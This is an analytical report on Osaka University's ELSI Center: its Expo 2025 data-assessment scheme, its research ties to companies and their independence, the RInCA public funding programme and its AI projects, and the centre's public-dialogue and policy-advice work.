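A company that wanted visitors' data first went through a screening checklist adapted from one used by London's transport authority. If it needed a full assessment, it described the benefits of its service, the data it would collect, the risks and its countermeasures. Each of the five reviewers then answered six questions about whether they could understand the description. Visitors could tap a picture of scales on the consent screen to see a summary and all five sets of answers.

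Ten services went through the process, eight of them in full. They included face recognition at the gates, payment by face and an app that used AI to suggest routes. Users set their data-sharing preferences about 2.8 million times, and Kishimoto reports no notable incidents. More than 1,000 comments arrived in the first month. Many commenters praised the explanations, while others said they were too long to read.

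This is a good way to show people an assessment when they need it. But the reviewers judged whether a service was clear, and a clear service can still be a bad idea. The panel chose this criterion deliberately, because lay reviewers were in no position to certify anything. A visitor in a hurry might still mistake five good marks for approval. When a reviewer found something unclear, the company could revise its report and resubmit it, so the process was better at improving the reports than the services. There were no incidents, but there was also no comparison group, and Kishimoto doesn't say how many people opened the assessments or refused to share data after reading them.

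He acknowledges other weaknesses. Staff were slow at handling facial recognition payments, a problem nobody had assessed. In a reward programme, each member's benefit shrank as more people joined. Data on arrival times helped the organisers plan evening promotions and fireworks, a benefit that was hard to foresee. Some services carried so little risk that they hardly needed an assessment. The fair was too short for a formal second assessment, so the organisers' staff did a simpler review.

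Kishimoto was assessing a scheme he had helped to build. In *新しいアイデアの社会実装として見た大阪・関西万博* (2025), he also discloses that he went to the fair 42 times and was a fan. One of the five reviewers, Amelia Katirai, had co-written the campus assessment. In a January 2026 talk, Kishimoto proposed the data arrangements as part of the fair's legacy, but he also listed public alarm at the fair's privacy policy among the gaps its organisers had faced.

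### Guidelines and reviews inside companies

From April 2020 to March 2025, the centre worked with nine companies on ten projects. The largest is with the online marketplace Mercari, whose research arm, mercari R4D, began working with the centre in 2020. Mercari published ethics guidelines for its research and development based on this work. The partners also worked on ethics review for the company's research, and ELSI NOTE 40 (April 2024) covers the introduction of an application form for that review.

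The partnership also produced ethical principles for AI. Two of the centre's researchers, Katirai and Yusuke Nagato, wrote a 2024 journal article on the trade-offs that arise when academics and a company draft such principles together. The partners also worked on Mercari's gender pay gap, and in July 2025 they opened a joint research institute at the centre. Osaka University already had 24 such institutes, but none in the humanities and social sciences.

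The advertising company Dentsu commissions research on data business from the centre, and much of this work has involved advising other firms. Kishimoto's 2024 slides on the centre list a review of an industry body's guidelines on location data from mobile devices and a review of how the recruitment company Recruit explains its use of data. Dentsu and the centre also helped Osaka Metro, which runs the city's underground, to write ethical guidelines on personal data, revise its privacy policy and train staff. More recently, the centre was reviewing draft AI ethics guidelines for the recruitment firm Persol Career.

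Mitsubishi Electric's project, which ran from May 2024 to March 2025, was about assessing the ethical, legal and social risks of particular uses of generative AI. Shunichi Sekiguchi, from the company's AI strategy group, spoke about governing such uses at the centre's forum in January 2025. The annual report does not specify the uses or include any findings.

The other partners are the research laboratories of the broadcaster NHK (a handbook for researchers), the office-equipment maker Ricoh (digital services that deal with people), PwC Consulting (quantum technology and insect feed), the surveying company Kumonos (3D virtual spaces) and NTT's social informatics laboratories (business risk, including privacy assessment for city data platforms).

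### The independence of the work

Kishimoto told Inui that the centre's staff are not consultants, though he conceded that writing guidelines and training a company's employees come close to consulting. He distinguishes consultants, who deliver an analysis and leave, from joint research, in which the company's own people work through the problem and learn to handle the next one themselves. He also thinks that companies have many questions for the humanities that scholars would never find in books, and that young researchers can build careers on the resulting papers. He links the centre's policy of publishing its results to the work being joint rather than commissioned. However, the centre itself describes its work for Dentsu as commissioned, and that work has also led to a journal article.

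There is a good practical argument for working with companies, since an outside critic would have found it hard to get Mercari to adopt a review procedure, or to see NEC's business closely enough to write a useful guide for it. But the centre's ties to companies are close. Heechul Ju is a chief research director at Dentsu and a guest associate professor at the centre, according to Ju's slides *データビジネスと哲学・倫理学をつなぐ* (2024). Mercari's research arm and the university have shared staff under a formal agreement.

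The campus assessment had the most overlapping roles. NEC supplied the system and helped to develop the method for assessing it, and one of the assessors, Takanori Tanaka, was an NEC employee on loan to the centre. Kishimoto and colleagues disclose this on the first page and say that Tanaka took part on the centre's behalf and had no direct connection with the NEC department that supplied the university. They also describe the centre as taking a third-party standpoint. The centre was more detached than the digitisation office, but it belongs to the university that bought the system, and it was then a research partner of NEC. If an assessor with neither connection had also scored the 13 risks, comparing the results would have shown how much the scores depended on who gave them.

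Publication is the centre's main safeguard, and it mostly publishes methods, guidelines and accounts of how people wrote them. These show that companies changed some of their documents and procedures, such as Osaka Metro's privacy policy and Mercari's research review. The annual report and the project lists contain no example of a product that a company withdrew or redesigned because of the centre's work. There may still have been such cases, since a company that quietly drops a risky product has no reason to announce it. Publishing the number of proposals that Mercari's reviewers approved, altered or rejected would reveal no trade secrets and would provide better evidence than another set of guidelines.

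## Public funding, public dialogue and policy advice

In September 2020, five months after the ELSI Center opened, its associate professor Ryuma Shineha began a project with ¥41.7 million from RInCA, the public funder RISTEX's programme for ELSI and RRI research. RISTEX has no product to sell, so its funding avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in the centre's work with companies. But public funders also have views on what ethical research is for, and RInCA's views have affected which projects get funded.

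### How RInCA works

Kaori Karasawa, a social psychologist at the University of Tokyo, has headed RInCA since it began in 2020, and RISTEX plans to run it until 2028. In a progress report for the programme's mid-term evaluation, *中間評価用資料（活動報告書）* (2023), Karasawa writes that the programme aims to have researchers look for ethical, legal and social problems from the earliest stage of a technology and get their findings to the laboratory quickly enough for scientists to use them. The programme is meant to produce working models of collaboration that other fields can copy.

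Karasawa asks applicants to start from how people think, biases included, and to work on problems as they arise in Japan instead of importing foreign theories. Karasawa also asks them to learn from earlier cases such as industrial pollution, mad cow disease and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Karasawa says this research should act as a navigator for innovation and that nobody should see it as a brake. This is close to the service role that some Japanese scholars of science and technology object to.

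RISTEX controls these projects more closely than a funder would control an ordinary research grant. They are commissioned research under contract, and Karasawa can adjust their budgets, merge them or close them. Each project has two advisers, and the programme's staff and advisers made 95 site visits between 2020 and 2022.

They also held 29 interviews about what RInCA calls fundamental questions. Before an interview, the project team fills in a sheet on the kind of society it hopes its work will lead to, why that society is desirable, and whether a different one might be equally good. The team then describes the dystopia its work could bring about. Finally, it has to write one question for the public, in about three lines that a high-school student could follow. Karasawa's staff turned the answers into a map of keywords, which they hoped to use in discussions with the public, but by August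 2023 nobody had used it that way.

Awards fund either a full project of up to three and a half years or a six-month planning study, in which a team defines its question and finds partners before applying for a full project.

| Round | Applications | Full projects | Planning studies | Money committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 68 | 6 | 12 | ¥289 million |
| 2021 | 41 | 5 | 6 | ¥218 million |
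| 2022 | 41 | 6 | 4 | ¥222 million |

The three rounds total ¥729 million before overheads, or roughly $5 million at the exchange rate of the time, over about five and a half years. The American genome institute's ELSI programme had more than four times that amount for fiscal 2023 alone.

Planning studies became the usual route to a full project. Five of the six full projects chosen in 2022 had started as one, and Karasawa's team worried that this might discourage newcomers. Women led 18 of the 88 applications for full projects in these three rounds but only one of the 17 that won funding, according to the annex to Karasawa's report. They led a larger share of planning studies, seven of 22. The numbers are small, but the imbalance is awkward for a programme that asks its projects to consider inclusion.

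The programme has since shrunk. In 2024 it received 28 applications and funded three projects and three planning studies, according to JST's announcement of that year's awards. In 2025 it received 15 applications and made two awards, according to JST's *社会技術研究開発事業における2025年度新規採択プロジェクトの決定について* (2025). The terms of the 2025 call explain part of the fall. JST's *2025年度（令和7年度）公募要領 科学技術の倫理的・法制度的・社会的課題（ELSI）への包括的実践研究開発プログラム* (2025) offered no planning studies, planned only about two awards, and capped budgets at ¥6 million to ¥12 million a year, compared with about ¥15 million in the first calls. But applications for full projects had already fallen from 35 in 2020 to 24 in 2022, before these cuts.

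The 2025 RInCA round was probably the last. JST's *2026年度（令和8年度）公募要領＜共通事項＞* (2026) invites applications to two other RISTEX programmes but not to RInCA. The dates are also consistent with this, since a full-length project that started in October 2025 would end in March 2029, the last month of fiscal 2028.

JST's evaluation committee reviewed RInCA in 2023, and as of March 2026 this was the only evaluation of the whole programme in JST's project database. Karasawa was frank about the programme's problems. From 2022 applicants could request smaller budgets, but nearly all asked for the maximum, presumably because they thought a modest bid would look weak. Some project leaders had never worked on ethical, legal and social issues before, and RISTEX had no arrangement for keeping them in the field after their funding ended. Individual researchers could not spread a method from one technology to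 another on their own.

The most serious problem is which projects the programme selects. RInCA had not funded any project devoted mainly to asking what a good society would value. Researchers had proposed some, but the selectors rated them below proposals that named a technology and promised a practical result. Karasawa suggested that RISTEX should instead commission a hand-picked team every few years to do this work. RInCA requires every project to discuss fundamental questions, but has found it hard to fund anyone to work on them full time. If researchers can raise these questions only in projects about a technology already under development, they will seldom conclude that nobody needs the technology.

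### The AI projects

Several of RInCA's projects deal with AI, although the programme covers everything from lab-grown meat to flying cars.

Makoto Usami, a legal philosopher at Kyoto University, received ¥40.8 million for a project that ran from October 2021 to March 2025. His team of philosophers and engineers studied how AI affects people's ability to run their own lives and how relations between people and machines are changing. They planned to turn the theory into a developers' code of conduct suited to Japan.

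Automated driving was further along, and Kimihiko Nakano's group at the University of Tokyo worked alongside trials of a self-driving bus. The project ran from September 2020 to March 2024 with ¥43.8 million in funding. The group held workshops with the public, including people with impaired sight, and surveyed people in several countries on how they react when an automated car has an accident or breaks a traffic rule. They also made a board game about traffic for players of high-school age and over. One of their main products was a code of conduct for building a society that accepts self-driving cars. The title presupposes that society should accept them, as one would expect from research designed as a navigator.

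The ELSI Center takes part in a ¥35.4 million project on software that uses data about pupils, led by Kei Kano of Shiga University and running from October 2022 to March 2026. The software ranges from mature tools, such as digital testing, to experimental ones meant to infer a child's emotions, concentration or worries, for example from the face. Kano's team sorts the issues into those concerning the principles behind the law, the detailed legal rules, and a country's culture. Culture matters because countries disagree about what school is for, so a safeguard that works in the United States may not suit Japan. The project is close to the center's own writing on AI in education.

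Yasuo Deguchi, a philosopher at Kyoto University, has ¥35 million over the same period to study "smart" communities. Deguchi worries that digital services are sold as a way for each person to manage alone, so people see less need for one another and communities weaken or turn into crowds. This effect is harder than most to detect in an ordinary risk assessment because no single user suffers an identifiable harm. The team is developing measures of how digital services affect a community and testing them in the city of Echizen and along the Odakyu railway line.

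The most speculative AI award was ¥5 million in 2020 for a planning study by Shigeru Taguchi of Hokkaido University. Taguchi wanted philosophers, scientists and company researchers to prepare for robots, AI systems and lab-grown brain tissue that people might come to treat as subjects in their own right. They would look for basic concepts that citizens and policymakers could use to discuss them. The study did not become a full project in either of the next two rounds.

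Later awards include a 2024 planning study on AI in mental health, led by Takahashi of Shinshu University, and a project on who should have priority on streets shared by pedestrians, scooters, delivery robots and self-driving cars. The 2025 call listed generative AI as a possible subject. By then RISTEX was also funding such work through a separate programme on trust in the information society. That programme's four awards in 2024 included studies of how to govern generative AI and of AI recreations of dead people. Osaka University is a partner in another of the four, on why people distrust conversational systems. The team on that project looks for obstacles to trust and tries to reduce them. It decided against techniques that simply increase trust because making people trust a system against their will seemed wrong.

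### What the Osaka project produced

Shineha's project, which ran until March 2024, studied how to assess technologies that are still taking shape. It covered regenerative medicine, genome editing, synthetic biology and molecular robotics, which builds tiny machines out of biological molecules. The team first analysed the issues each field raised. It then brought scientists, citizens and others together to discuss them, and used the results to help write guidelines and scenarios for the field. Repeating this across fields was meant to show which parts of the method worked generally. A project summary from January 2021 lists the University of Edinburgh and Japan's regenerative medicine society among the partners. It also lists the centre's client Dentsu, so public and company money were not wholly separate.

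The best-documented results are in molecular robotics, where Shineha worked with a second RInCA project, led by the molecular robotics researcher Ken Komiya. They held a citizens' workshop on possible uses for such robots and discussed the results with the scientists. From this they drew up a list of 17 ethical, legal and social issues, which they published in the ELSI NOTE series. Science communicators from Miraikan, the national science museum in Tokyo, helped them hold further conversations with the public. Younger members of the team also used anthropological methods to record how the ELSI researchers and scientists talked to each other.

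This work built on a RISTEX project on information technology and molecular robots that Shineha led from 2017 to 2021. In April 2021, evaluators praised the robotics part, in which the team had analysed media coverage, run public dialogues and advised scientists writing an ethics code for their field. But the project's software, an online platform called Nutshell where people with different interests were to debate new technology, was still unfinished. The evaluators told the team to think harder about the burden of taking part.

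Both projects were judged overall to have achieved sufficient results. Karasawa, who ran the programme, evaluated the second in May 2024 and commended its clear goals, coordination between partners and control of progress, which are mostly strengths of management. A list of 17 issues is useful to scientists who want to know what to consider, but it would be a stronger result if a laboratory had changed an experiment because of it.

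Another link between Osaka and the funder is Tadashi Kobayashi, an emeritus professor of the university who headed RISTEX when RInCA began. The awards do not suggest favouritism towards Osaka. Its researchers led two of the 39 awards from 2020 to 2022: Shineha's project and a ¥3 million planning study at the datability institute on genetic scores that predict health, intelligence and behaviour. Kyoto University led three full projects in the same period. None of RInCA's advisers in 2023 worked at Osaka.

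Shineha has since moved to Keio University in Tokyo. The centre keeps the published notes but loses Shineha's knowledge of the scientists and ability to get them to attend, which are much of the skill in this kind of assessment.

### Asking the public

The centre's own dialogue work is smaller in scale. In 2024, about 660 people visited its booth on the "school of the future", where it collected 33 letters.

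This is an inexpensive way to learn about hopes and fears that researchers hadn't thought of, and even a single letter can reveal one. Researchers can't tell from the letters how common a view is, because people who stop at such a booth are probably more interested in education or technology than most, and only a small share of them sit down to write. If 20 of the 33 had welcomed AI teachers, researchers would have learned almost nothing about what Japanese parents want.

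ELSI NOTE 67 sets out a more structured design, using a method called Q-sort, for a study of people's views on AI in healthcare. Each participant places a stack of statement cards on a grid that runs from "most disagree" to "most agree". The grid has few spaces at the ends and many in the middle, so nobody can agree strongly with everything. A participant who wants both quick diagnosis and a human doctor, for example, has to decide which matters more.

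In a Q-sort study, the researcher calculates how closely each person's whole arrangement of cards matches everyone else's, whereas a survey researcher usually looks at how answers to one question go with answers to another. The Q-sort researcher then looks for clusters of people who sorted the cards in similar ways and treats each cluster as a shared point of view. One cluster might consist of people who would accept AI provided a doctor stays responsible, and another of people who care mostly about who gets their data.

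A few dozen participants can be enough, because the aim is to find which points of view exist. The researcher therefore picks people who are likely to differ, rather than the representative sample an opinion poll needs. If half of the participants fall into one cluster, that doesn't mean half of the public thinks the same way. The choice of cards also limits what the study can find. If no card says that hospitals should do without AI, a participant who thinks so has no good way to show it.

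A hospital could use the results to check whether its plans overlook a group of patients. If a ministry wanted to know how many people would refuse an AI diagnosis, it would need to survey a random sample of the population, perhaps with questions based on the viewpoints found in the Q-sort.

### Advice to government

RISTEX's evaluators distinguish between outputs and outcomes. An *output* is something a project makes or does, such as a report, a set of recommendations or a workshop. An *outcome* is a change in what people think or do, or in a law or norm, usually within two or three years after the work ends. In these terms, most of the centre's known contributions to policy are outputs.

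In October 2020 the centre gave evidence at an education ministry hearing. Kishimoto and four co-authors wrote a March 2024 think-tank report about rebuilding the science policy system so that it can deal with social problems (Shiroyama, Kishimoto, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024, *社会課題対応のための科学技術政策システムの再構築*). Both show that people in or near government think the centre is worth listening to, but not that officials changed what they did as a result. Kishimoto's place on the Expo 2025 data panel is better evidence of influence, since the organisers used the panel's assessment scheme, though only for the fair itself.

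Another RInCA project got closer to national decisions. During the pandemic, a team under Mikihito Tanaka of Waseda University interviewed groups of people about their lives and attitudes to vaccines. The team supplied the findings several times to the health ministry's advisory board, where they became official meeting papers. Even this proves only that the board received the research. Showing influence would require finding a recommendation that changed from one meeting to the next and linking that change to the interviews.

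The clearest outcome of an Osaka project came when Japan's molecular robotics researchers adopted ethical principles for their field, which Shineha's team had advised on drafting. The researchers had asked for help and could put the advice into effect themselves, whereas a ministry has more people to satisfy.

ELSI NOTE 60 examines a harder case, AI in child protection, including systems in Mie Prefecture and at the national children's agency. These systems estimate the danger to a child to help officials decide whether to remove the child from home. Officials may leave a child with an abuser if the estimate is too low, or break up a family without good reason if it is too high. Users of Osaka's face-recognition doors could opt out, but a family under investigation cannot, so the safeguards have to come from the system's accuracy, staff training and the family's chance to contest the decision.

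In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed an AI law that promotes the development and use of AI, has the government draw up a national plan and guidelines, and asks companies to cooperate, but sets no fines for those that don't. The law leaves much to judgement, so the guidelines and the people who advise on them will matter a good deal. The centre's campus assessment is useful experience for giving such advice, though self-assessment under a voluntary guideline would have the same weakness as the centre's company work.

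The centre also works on this problem abroad through AIOLIA, an EU-funded project that turns general principles of AI ethics into practical guidance and training. European partners have to apply such guidance under the EU's AI Act, which does include fines. The partnership lets the Osaka researchers see which parts of their approach still work when an outside authority can check the result.
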